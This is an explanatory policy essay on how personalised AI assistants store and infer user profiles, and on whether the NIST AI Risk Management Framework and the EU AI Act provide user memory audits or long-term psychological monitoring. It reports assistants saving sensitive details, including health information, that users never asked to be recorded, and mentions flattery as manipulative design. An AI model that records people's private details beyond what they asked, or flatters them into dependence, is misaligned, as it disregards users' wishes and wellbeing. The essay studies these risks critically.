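# User-facing audits and long-term psychological effects of personalised AI: what the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act leave out

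## How personalised assistants work, and what the two frameworks are said to miss

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot that adapts its answers to one user's history, preferences or inferred traits. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on shielding private details from such systems, notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information from earlier conversations and use it in later ones. This stored information is usually called memory. It saves people from having to explain their job, diet or camera equipment again in each conversation. It also gives the company a growing description of each user, including much that the user never asked it to record.

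The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US government, and the EU AI Act, a binding law, come up often in general discussions of AI governance. In *The Memory Wars* (August 2025), Mario Brcic claims that neither deals with users' ability to audit an assistant's memory or with the long-term psychological effects of heavy personalisation. The claim is hard to judge without knowing what an assistant stores and what happens to that information afterwards.

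### From a conversation to a stored profile

The language model in an assistant processes only the text it receives as input. That input has a maximum length, called the context window, and at the start of a new conversation it contains nothing from the previous one. Memory is the software around the model that carries information from one conversation to the next.

The simplest kind of memory is the saved entry, one stored statement about the user. OpenAI introduced saved entries in ChatGPT in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a newer memory system, the model at first wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the mechanism in real accounts. After a user sends a message, the model can pass a short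 statement to an internal tool named "bio", which stores it for future conversations, whether or not the user asked for this.

Usually the user has not asked for an entry to be saved. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and then donated it. The histories held 2,050 saved entries across 65 of the 80 accounts. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed a message in which the user asked for something to be remembered or forgotten. The researchers detected these requests by searching for words like "remember", "store" and "note that", so they will have missed some requests worded differently and probably counted a few messages that were not requests. Only a very large error would change the finding that most entries were unrequested. Each participant had at least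 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample is fairly good for studying the people for whom memory matters most, but not for studying people in general.

The entries are more personal than the word "preferences" suggests. Dash and colleagues had a language model label each entry, and it found psychological information in 52% of them. That category is broad, covering goals and tastes as well as emotions and beliefs, but in one entry they print, the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. The labels for personal data are rough; human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the model 74% of the time on average. Made-up entries seem to be a smaller problem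 than intimate ones, since the researchers judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had told the system.

Saved entries are now only part of memory. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on a user's past conversations, including material that never became an entry; OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes the result as "insights" gathered from earlier chats. An assistant can get at old conversations by searching them at the moment a new message arrives. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) sets out one such search in detail. The system converts the new message into a list of numbers, a vector $e_q$, that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vector $e_m$ of each stored memory by cosine similarity:

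$$\text{sim}(e_q, e_m) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_m}{\lVert e_q \rVert \, \lVert e_m \rVert}$$

The score is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. The system keeps a fixed number of top-scoring memories and drops any below a minimum score, to keep irrelevant material out of the reply. For recent memories, it also fetches the exchanges just before and after for context. ChatGPT's own search may not work exactly this way.

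Assistants can also process old conversations in advance. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming": a background process reads across many chats and writes a running synthesis of what is relevant about the user. In the system OpenAI launched in 2026, this synthesis became the main form of memory. It updates over time, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. This kind of processing makes it harder to separate what an assistant stores from what it infers. *PromptPET* describes assistants as increasingly turning accumulated data into an inferred profile of the user's interests, goals and beliefs, which goes beyond anything the user stated.

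Whatever the source of the material, the last step is much the same. Software pastes the selected memories, the profile, the most recent messages and the new question into the model's input. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), which tests the memory of persistent assistants, shows this in an assistant called Hermes. Hermes keeps two text files, one of general memories and one describing the user, and both go straight into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation. A separate tool searches past sessions. With this design, an assistant may hold several true statements about someone and still work from a misleading picture of their life. In one test, the files listed a brother, Eetu, and a close contact, Helena, but nothing in them connected the two. The search returned an out-of-date episode, and Hermes never recovered the fact that Eetu helps Helena with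 transport on market weekends.

This kind of memory changes the input to the model, not the model itself, and the user does not normally see that input. ChatGPT offers a partial view through a page summarising what it remembers and a list of "Sources" under some replies. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. Memory can also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete an entry saved from it.

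### Personalisation is not personality

People who worry about assistants that "know" their users often have two different things in mind. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on privacy policy, distinguishes personalisation from personality. Personalisation covers features that adapt a system to an individual's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Meta AI does this if it remembers that a user is vegan and stops suggesting omelettes. Personality covers human-like traits, such as being friendly, humorous or sceptical. ChatGPT's voices are an example, with one described as "easygoing and versatile" and another as "animated and earnest", and every user is offered the same selection.

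Personality and personalisation can exist without each other. A chatbot can have a warm manner but no memory of its users, and a dry assistant with a long memory can be highly personalised. The two also reinforce each other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, a blog version of the brief, suggests that remembered details can give users the false impression that a system understands and cares for them, while a persona that seems sad when users hold back may lead them to share more details for the system to remember.

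The distinction between personalisation and personality is useful for reading laws, because a rule about stored data and a rule about human-like behaviour would cover different products. It is less useful for sorting harms. Berrick and Gray list addictive experiences as a risk of personalisation and emotional dependency as a risk of personality, but it is not obvious how to tell these apart in a person who talks to a chatbot every night. When an assistant has both features, researchers cannot determine which one is responsible for a harm unless they vary the features separately.

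### The two frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January 2023, under a mandate from Congress. The framework is a voluntary resource for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Part 1 explains how to think about risk and describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, transparency and privacy. Part 2, the "Core", divides risk management into four functions: Govern, which applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, and Map, Measure and Manage, which the organisation can apply to particular systems. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, which produces text and images. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison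 of governance instruments, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the companion document. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is under revision, so the main text may soon change. The changes that the White House requested in July 2025, as NIST (2023) lists them on its resource site, concern misinformation, diversity and climate change rather than memory.

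The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It applies mainly to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. It also covers companies outside the EU that place systems on the EU market. Dhiman describes four tiers, with duties that increase with risk: prohibited practices; high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, which carry the heaviest duties; systems with only transparency duties; and all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August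 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the risk-based approach remains. A system's tier depends largely on whether its intended purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance. A general-purpose assistant, a chatbot for many tasks, has no single intended purpose, so its classification under the Act is not obvious.

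### Brcic's claim and its two halves

*The Memory Wars*, by Brcic of the University of Zagreb, is mostly about "cognitive sovereignty", the ability of people and nations to keep thinking for themselves when companies hold detailed memories of them. Its claim about the frameworks is a single sentence late in the paper, in a passage recommending that legislators require companies to disclose memory contents to users. Brcic grants that both frameworks cover transparency and accountability, but writes that they "do not address" memory audits for users or the long-term psychological effects of "hyper-personalization". He cites both documents but quotes no article or function from either, and does not consider what their defenders might point to.

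An assertion this brief can still be right. It does, however, run together two complaints that call for different evidence.

The audit gap is the claim that the frameworks give users no means of examining the memory or profile a system keeps about them. A user-facing audit here means a check, made by the user against a stated standard, of what a system holds about them, where that information came from and how it changes the answers. A settings page that lists saved entries does only part of this. The claim is hard to test mainly because a framework can address memory without using the word. A general duty of transparency might cover it, and NIST wrote its framework to suit any use of AI. It would be easy to show that neither text mentions such audits, but it matters more whether either would oblige, or at least advise, a company to let users carry them out.

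The 80 people whose histories Dash and colleagues studied obtained them through a right of access in the GDPR, which is not one of Brcic's two frameworks. Researchers could then match each saved entry to the message that triggered it. So even if the two frameworks don't provide what Brcic wants, the GDPR could give much of it to users who have the patience to request a file and the skill to read it.

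The monitoring gap is the claim that neither framework requires anyone to track the long-term psychological effects of personalised AI. Exporting the data a company stores would not close this gap, because tracking these effects requires measuring people over time. The wording of the frameworks is again looser than the claim implies. NIST states that AI risks can be long-term as well as short-term and can fall on individuals, which leaves room for psychological effects but does not direct anyone to track them. The claim also assumes that there are effects worth tracking. Brcic argues for this mainly by analogy, drawing on research into how people hand mental work over to tools and on a philosophical argument that such tools can become part of the mind. He also lists users' psychological attachment among the things that future work should measure. Monitoring would provide better evidence,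 so the thin evidence of harm does not rule it out, but it does affect how much monitoring would be reasonable to require.

### An example: Ana

Ana, an invented example, is an adult who has used a general-purpose assistant nearly every night for eight months. She began with work emails and now mostly talks through her day. The assistant holds 40 saved entries about her, compared with an average of about 32 among the accounts in the ChatGPT study that had any. She asked it to save two of them. Another records that she fears failure in career decisions, much like the real entry that Dash and colleagues found. Over the same months, she has started calling her friends less often. No single reply she received was objectionable, and a reviewer who read them all would find them polite, sensible and often helpful.

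Suppose Ana opens her settings and finds the entry about failure. She can delete it, but she may not be able to tell which conversation it came from, or whether it is a fair reading of what she said or only reflects one bad evening. She also cannot easily find out whether it has affected the assistant's answers since. If the assistant advised her in March to stay in her current job, the entry may have influenced that advice, or the assistant may have given anyone the same advice. To find out, someone would have to ask the assistant the same question with and without the entry, probably several times, and compare the answers.

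The change in Ana's calls to her friends is harder to assess. A safety check that examines replies one at a time would pass every one of them, because the change shows only across some 240 evenings and most of it happened away from the screen. The assistant also may not be the cause. Ana might have started a more tiring job, or two of her friends might have moved away, and she might be talking to the assistant because she was already lonely. It would be impossible to tell which of these is true from her chat history alone.

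## What the NIST framework asks organisations to do for users

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework for organisations, and users appear in it mainly as people to protect and consult. NIST describes its primary audience as those who carry out or manage the design, deployment and evaluation of AI systems. End users belong to a separate audience, along with researchers, advocacy groups and standards bodies, whose role is to inform the primary audience. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argued in its comment on the second draft that communities affected by AI need more than a "consultative" role in development.

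### Users in the four functions

The framework's Core divides Govern, Map, Measure and Manage into categories, and these into numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result an organisation should achieve but mostly leaves the method open. NIST repeats the wording of many subcategories in its companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called the Profile.

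The Govern function covers policies and responsibilities. Govern 5.1 calls for practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people outside the development team about effects on individuals and society. An organisation can do this with a complaints form, a panel of users or a contract with a research firm.

Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Map 1.1 includes the system's positive and negative impacts on individuals, so this covers psychological harm. The framework opens with a chart of possible harms, in which harm to people includes threats to their physical, psychological or economic safety, according to *NIST Releases New AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A company that maps the risks of an assistant should therefore consider how nightly conversations might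 affect someone, though it is free to conclude that the risk is small.

Two subcategories of the Measure function are relevant to memory. Measure 2.8 asks the organisation to examine and document risks related to transparency and accountability, and Measure 2.10 asks it to do the same for the system's privacy risk. Both cover risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a company that never listed memory as a risk is not asked to examine it. Neither subcategory asks the company to show the resulting documents to users, or to show each user their own saved entries.

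NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people interacting with a system have information about the system and its outputs. If a saved entry shaped an answer, the entry is arguably information about that output, so transparency could include showing it to the user. But NIST also writes that the level of information should suit the person's role, and that organisations should consider the need to protect proprietary information. A company could read this as permission to publish only a general description of its memory feature.

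Measure 3.3 comes closest to giving users something they can do. It calls for processes that let end users "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and for organisations to build the results into their evaluation metrics. NIST's Playbook, an online collection of suggestions for each subcategory, adds that organisations should act on this feedback and share it. But people can only appeal an outcome they recognise. Someone refused a loan knows about the refusal, whereas a user who gets cautious career advice because of an old saved entry can't tell from the advice that the entry affected it.

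Manage 4.1 calls for "post-deployment AI system monitoring plans", including ways to capture and evaluate users' input, appeal and override, and incident response. NIST also recommends continuous risk management throughout a system's life. But under Manage 4.1 the organisation monitors the system, so a plan that tracked errors, outages and complaints would fit the wording even if it didn't follow any users over time.

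Two further subcategories cover risks that are hard to measure, such as slow psychological effects. Measure 3.2 asks organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that have no good metrics yet. Measure 1.1 asks them to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. This encourages honest record-keeping, but it also means a company can follow the framework by writing down that it does not measure long-term effects.

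### Human-AI Configuration

One of the Profile's twelve risks is "Human-AI Configuration". NIST defines this as arrangements of, or interactions between, a person and an AI system that can lead the person to wrongly attribute human qualities to the system, distrust it without good reason ("algorithmic aversion"), defer to it too much ("automation bias"), over-rely on it or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST adds that entanglement "could lead to negative psychological impacts".

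Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a comment written before NIST published the final Profile, illustrates entanglement with Replika, a chatbot marketed as an "AI Friend". When the developer removed the app's erotic features, some users complained that the company had interfered with their romantic relationships. *Emotional Entanglement* also points out that entanglement is harder to foresee in products not designed as companions, which include general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

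NIST links 58 suggested actions to Human-AI Configuration: 14 under Govern, 10 under Map, 23 under Measure and 11 under Manage. Many are also linked to other risks. The actions are grouped by subject below.

| Subject | Actions | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and recourse | 7 | Write a feedback policy with clear instructions and any means of recourse; set aside time and money for outreach and recourse; use feedback to judge the impact of generated content; collect structured feedback to catch subtle shifts in quality or in fit with social values; evaluate content that users report and update the system; consider analysing users' sentiment; check that staff who handle reports can assess and escalate them |
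| Information for users and others | 7 | Explain interactions before they begin; consider disclosing the use of AI; test whether user instructions are adequate; contribute to training materials on capabilities and limits; tell people when and why a system is being switched off; share reports on updates; use visual aids to explain how a model behaves |
| Tests and consultation | 9 | Use representative data and participants; involve end users in early testing, including crisis scenarios; decide which groups to consult; run evaluations with people who know or represent the setting; keep the model's developers from running feedback exercises; develop metrics for those exercises; use their results in decisions on release and retirement; share test results with those who approve release; test in real-world conditions |
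| Origin of content | 6 | Check whether users understand where content came from; document how origin tracking affects privacy and security; survey users on satisfaction and perceived authenticity; ask what they expect of origin tracking; study how they perceive and act on content; record their feedback on origin and quality |
| Privacy | 3 | Let human subjects withdraw or revoke consent to the use of their data; make it harder to link generated content to individuals; attack the system to see whether it reveals private information |
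| Incidents | 5 | Review responses to past incidents; report incidents to those affected; check the skills of the people who respond; plan for failures in third-party technology; practise responding to harmful content and analyse its causes |
| Suppliers | 2 | Vet vendors for privacy, security and other risks; review contracts for liability, notice of incidents and unauthorised data collection |
| Roles, rules and records | 12 | List oversight roles and sensitive data in the system inventory; adjust staff roles over the system's life; define acceptable uses and queries to refuse; involve relevant parties in identifying risks; plan how to measure risks; build interdisciplinary teams; separate tests of people from tests of the AI; avoid judging capability from anecdotes; record how human expertise improves the system; record instructions to data labellers and testers; monitor whether risk controls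 work; use human moderators where appropriate |
| Effects on people and new risks | 7 | Consider users' emotional entanglement when retiring a system; track the outcomes of human-AI arrangements; choose measures that would reveal new impacts; review unexpected impacts with those who supply data and algorithms; record human-like features of the interface; assess the wellbeing of workers exposed to disturbing material; set up a process for spotting emerging risks |

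None of the 58 concerns stored memory. None would have a company let users inspect what a system holds about them.

In its discussion of data privacy, NIST comes close to describing an inferred profile. It says that generative models may combine scattered pieces of information to infer sensitive facts that a user never disclosed, and that these inferences can harm a person even when they are wrong. Yet the three actions NIST lists under Measure 2.10, the subcategory on privacy risk, are to test for leaks, ask users about the origin of content and remove duplicates from training data.

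Two other actions offer users less than they first appear to. One would let people revoke consent to "present or future use of their data", but it appears under a subcategory on evaluations with human subjects, so it seems to protect research participants rather than ordinary customers. The other asks companies to track "rectification requests", which are requests to correct data, because corrections might make it harder to verify where content came from, but it does not suggest giving users a way to make these requests.

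The psychological side gets more attention, though in odd places. Only one of the 58 labelled actions mentions emotional entanglement, and it applies when a company shuts a system down. This action would have suited the Replika case. Another action, which NIST did not label with this risk, lists entanglement among the factors to consider when a company sorts its systems into risk levels. No action that applies while people are using the product mentions entanglement. The only labelled action that refers to wellbeing is about workers who see violent or sexual material while training and maintaining models.

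NIST's closest suggestion for tracking effects over months is to "continually monitor and track the outcomes of human-GAI configurations", where GAI means generative AI. An organisation could follow this by asking users about their friendships every quarter or by counting how often office staff overrule a drafting tool, because NIST gives no time period and does not say which outcomes matter. In a separate action on monitoring after release, NIST lists false content, weapons information and cyber risks, but not Human-AI Configuration.

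How NIST set the Profile's scope explains much of this. The public working group behind the Profile limited itself to governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. This is probably why six of the actions labelled with a risk about human attachment and trust deal with the origin of content. NIST also included only risks already supported by evidence, and acknowledged that gaps in measurement made "longitudinal risks", those that develop over time, hard to estimate. Later versions may add risks as evidence appears.

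The Profile's definition of an incident could help a little, because it includes psychological harm and covers a "series of events" as well as a single one. A slow decline in a user's mental health over many evenings might therefore qualify, but someone would first have to notice it and connect it to the assistant.

### What NIST has since found about monitoring

NIST returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a report by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Rao, Keller et al., 2026). The report drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers by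 theme.

The result was six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules. Human factors monitoring measures how people and systems interact. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, and its guiding question is whether the system promotes "human flourishing". A personalised assistant's effects on its users would fall mainly under human factors and large-scale impacts.

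Relative to the other categories, human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this category. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since the workshop participants were invited or self-selected and the papers came partly from following citations. The participants' specific complaints are more informative. One said that people were not thinking enough about the feedback loop between humans and AI systems, in which each changes how the other behaves. Another asked how to document the ways "users change behavior based on using these systems". Participants also asked how to monitor manipulative design, such as flattery and human-like presentation.

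In the report, Rao and colleagues describe long-term tracking as a practical burden because it needs extra logging and a longer period of observation, and some changes show up only after a delay. They place this problem under functionality, where the main worry is whether the system gets worse. A company could solve it and still not know whether its users were doing worse. Rao and colleagues also record a broader open question from participants, who asked how to think about monitoring over the long term instead of incident by incident.

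Measures of human benefit are even less developed. Participants asked how to define impact at all, and Rao and colleagues cite work that describes assessing AI's effects on wellbeing as relatively new. Chat records cannot fill the gap, because they do not show all of AI's effects on people's lives. Reports of individual incidents can miss a harm that affects thousands of people slightly, because none of them has anything obvious to report.

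Even simple methods have problems. One participant warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that unhappy users are the most likely to answer. Another described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the full rules on human subjects. More detailed monitoring can also invade privacy, especially when people confide in the assistant. Companies may have little reason to do any of this. One participant complained of a "lack of requirements (or more generally incentives)" for AI makers to worry about harm to people.

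AI 800-4 contains no such requirement. Rao and colleagues describe its main contribution as identifying and documenting challenges and reporting experts' views. The framework describes results that an organisation should achieve, and the Profile suggests steps towards them, but AI 800-4 has no comparable list of steps for a company to follow. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST invites comments while it considers how best to support those who monitor AI systems. A legislature, a customer or NIST could later turn the findings into a rule or a standard, but someone would have to decide which measures to require. AI 800-4's open questions include who should monitor, how often, and how monitoring differs from auditing.

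### What Ana would get

Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant follows the framework and the Profile carefully. Under Map, it notes that some people will use a general-purpose assistant to talk through their day, and lists psychological effects and the storage of sensitive details as risks. It documents both under Measure. It opens a channel for complaints and appeals, staffed by people who can make changes, and monitors the product after release.

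Ana could use that channel to report the entry about her fear of failure, and a member of staff might agree that it was unfair and remove it. The channel is useful, but she could already delete the entry herself. She still could not find out which conversation it came from, what else the system had inferred about her, or whether the entry had influenced the advice she received in March. The company might build tools that show users this information and cite Measure 2.8 as its reason, or it could decide not to and document the remaining risk under the same subcategory.

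Ana's fading friendships would be harder to detect. She has no complaint, so the complaints channel would record nothing. Sentiment analysis, which the Profile suggests considering, would probably classify her 240 conversations as pleasant. NIST also mentions collecting information on outcomes and harms from users after release, with their informed consent, so the company could ask a sample of users every few months how often they see friends. It could instead satisfy Measure 1.1 by recording long-term effects among the risks it does not measure.

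### Outcomes without methods

NIST's defenders could reply that this is deliberate. The framework has to work for a hospital, a bank and a chatbot company, so it should name outcomes and let each organisation choose its methods. Any detailed instructions on memory written when NIST published the framework in January 2023 would have become outdated, because OpenAI introduced saved entries in ChatGPT more than a year later. NIST also warns that organisations can oversimplify or game fixed metrics. A rule that counted hours of use, for instance, might lead a company to shorten conversations without making anyone less dependent.

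Organisations can also turn these general outcomes into concrete requirements without further detail from NIST. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible AI use, does this with Govern 5.1 and Manage 4.1. It says that before continuing to use a system, its owner should be able to promise that a person will read any report of a wrong or misleading answer, and that repeated reports will lead to changes. In higher-risk uses, people must also be able to take an issue to a human for review.

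This defence is weak when applied to the missing user-facing audit. Letting users see what a system holds about them is itself an outcome, and NIST could have stated it in one line while leaving the design to companies. NIST does not avoid detail on principle, since the Profile mentions digital watermarks, sentiment analysis and the removal of duplicate training data. Brcic is right about this half of the claim. A company can fit a user-facing audit into the framework, and some of the wording would support it, but neither the framework nor the Profile advises one.

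NIST is easier to defend on the monitoring gap. It names psychological harm, emotional entanglement and monitoring after release, so Brcic's statement that the framework does "not address" long-term psychological effects is too strong if the Profile counts as part of it. But NIST never puts these pieces together and asks anyone to follow users over time. That was excusable in 2024 because the methods were immature, and AI 800-4 suggests that they still are. However, leaving the choice of method to companies assumes that they have usable methods and some reason to apply them. NIST concedes in the framework that using it will not, on its own, create the right incentives. A company that earns more when people talk to its assistant every night has a particular reason to avoid examining the effects on them too closely.

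### The state of the revision

NIST's own pages list no version 2.0 of the framework, although several vendors' websites announce that NIST has published one. The main page, where NIST would announce a new version, states that version 1.0 "is being revised", and NIST's *Executive Summary* page also describes a revision in progress. According to the Playbook's *Manage* page, NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework. The name "2.0" would also imply a major revision, because NIST changes the first number only for those and would call a minor revision 1.1.

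The deletions that the White House requested could affect Map 1.2, which asks for demographically diverse teams, but they do not concern feedback, appeal or monitoring. NIST could make other changes, though its most recent addition, a concept note of April 2026, is for a profile on critical infrastructure. The framework also provides for a formal review by 2028, with input from outside NIST. Readers following the revision may see the term "super intelligence", which US agencies have used for AI since an order of September 2026. Examples are NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page first published in 2017, and its *Cyber SI Profile*.

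## What the EU AI Act requires users to be told

The NIST framework lets companies decide what to tell users. The EU AI Act imposes duties, and a company that breaches its transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. "Transparency" can mean at least four things, and whether these duties amount to anything like a user-facing audit depends on which meaning applies.

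Notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. System information describes how the system works in general, including its purpose and limits. An explanation gives the reasons for one decision. Access shows people what a system holds about them. Notice doesn't provide what a user-facing audit needs, which is mainly access, but also something close to an explanation, because the user wants to know how a saved entry changes the answers.

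| Article | Kind of transparency | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Notice | Providers make sure people know they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 26(11) | Notice | Deployers tell people when a high-risk system in a listed use makes, or helps to make, decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | System information | Providers of high-risk systems give deployers instructions for use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
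| 86 | Explanation | Deployers explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems in listed uses | Formally 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| 85 | None, but it helps to enforce the rest | Authorities take complaints about breaches of the Act into account | 2 August 2026 |

The table has no row for access because no article of the Act gives people a right to see what an AI system has stored or inferred about them. The law firm Steptoe describes the Act's individual rights as limited compared with those in other EU laws such as the GDPR.

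### Notice under Article 50

Article 50(1) requires providers to design an assistant so that the people who use it know it is an AI system. The purpose is to help them make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and judge how far to trust it. Two weeks before the duty took effect, the European Commission explained how it reads the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they matter because the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against many of the best-known assistants.

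Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. A banner or an opening message that plainly identifies the system as AI would be enough. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a vague label such as "assistant", or a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

A provider need not give notice where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, limiting it to cases with "almost no doubt left". One of the factors to weigh is a system's capacity for "advanced personalised interaction". The Commission would exempt a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a system open to a general public that includes children, older people or others to whom the interaction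 may be less obvious. In practice, nearly every consumer assistant therefore has to give notice.

The Commission is less clear about how often users must be notified. It expects one prominent notice before a person's first interaction to be enough in most cases, but elsewhere in the guidelines it asks for notice at the start of an interactive session, which could mean every new conversation. It also warns that people stop noticing messages that appear too often.

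The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for some uses. These include long-running conversations in sensitive settings, where users may be distressed or at risk of "addiction-like behaviours", and systems such as AI companions that may lead people to form emotional attachments or dependencies. A provider must also make sure the system identifies itself as AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be unsure whether it is AI.

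In this guidance, the Commission accepts that dependence can develop over a long series of conversations, but it only expects providers to repeat the notice that the user is talking to an AI. A company can send these reminders for years without checking whether they change anyone's behaviour, and someone who has become dependent on an assistant may already know that it is software.

The rest of Article 50 adds little for the user of an assistant. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that other software can detect it. Article 50(4) concerns deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Article 50(3) requires deployers of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but the Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which are data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face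 or voice. An assistant that concludes from typed messages that someone fears failure therefore falls outside the definition. Even where the duty applies, the deployer has to reveal only that the system is operating, not what it has inferred.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act's other duties to inform people depend on whether a system is high-risk. High-risk status also brings duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring after release. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can count as high-risk in two ways.

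First, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this rule. A system used solely for convenience or for "user assistance" unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chatbot added to a regulated product to answer customers' questions would therefore not normally be high-risk on this ground.

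The second way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a plain-language summary, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, such as ranking job applicants. The list does not include keeping someone company, answering everyday questions or remembering details of a user's life.

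A provider whose system does have a listed use may still escape under Article 6(3), if the system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
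- it only prepares for an assessment in one of the listed uses.

Under Article 6(3), this exemption does not apply to any listed system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, interests or behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a police tool that estimates how much danger a possible victim of domestic violence is in. Its provider cannot claim the exemption because the tool has a listed use and involves profiling.

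The Act's sentence on profiling applies only to "an AI system referred to in Annex III". Profiling removes an exemption from systems already on that list, but does not add any system to it. An assistant outside Annex III might therefore record its user's fears, politics and health over several years, which is profiling on any ordinary reading, and still be subject to none of the duties for high-risk systems.

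The same assistant can become high-risk when put to another use. If a recruitment firm turned it into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm would take on the duties of a provider, because ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use. Emotion recognition is also on the list, so an assistant designed to infer emotions from the sound of its user's voice would be high-risk. Analysing only the user's words, however extensively, would not bring the assistant under these heavier rules.

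It remains unclear how the Act classifies some borderline cases, such as a general-purpose assistant that many people use for a listed purpose although its provider has not promoted it for that. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and later put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation. The law firm Paul, Weiss still described them as a draft when it wrote about the Omnibus, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Final guidelines could clarify such borderline cases, but they could not add a use to Annex III.

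### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 6, 13 and 26. For systems in listed uses, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union says in the preamble that it postponed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce them were late.

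Article 50 took effect on its original date, 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but the European Commission has said explicitly that they got no extra time to tell people they were dealing with AI. That duty now covers every consumer assistant on the EU market, whatever its release date.

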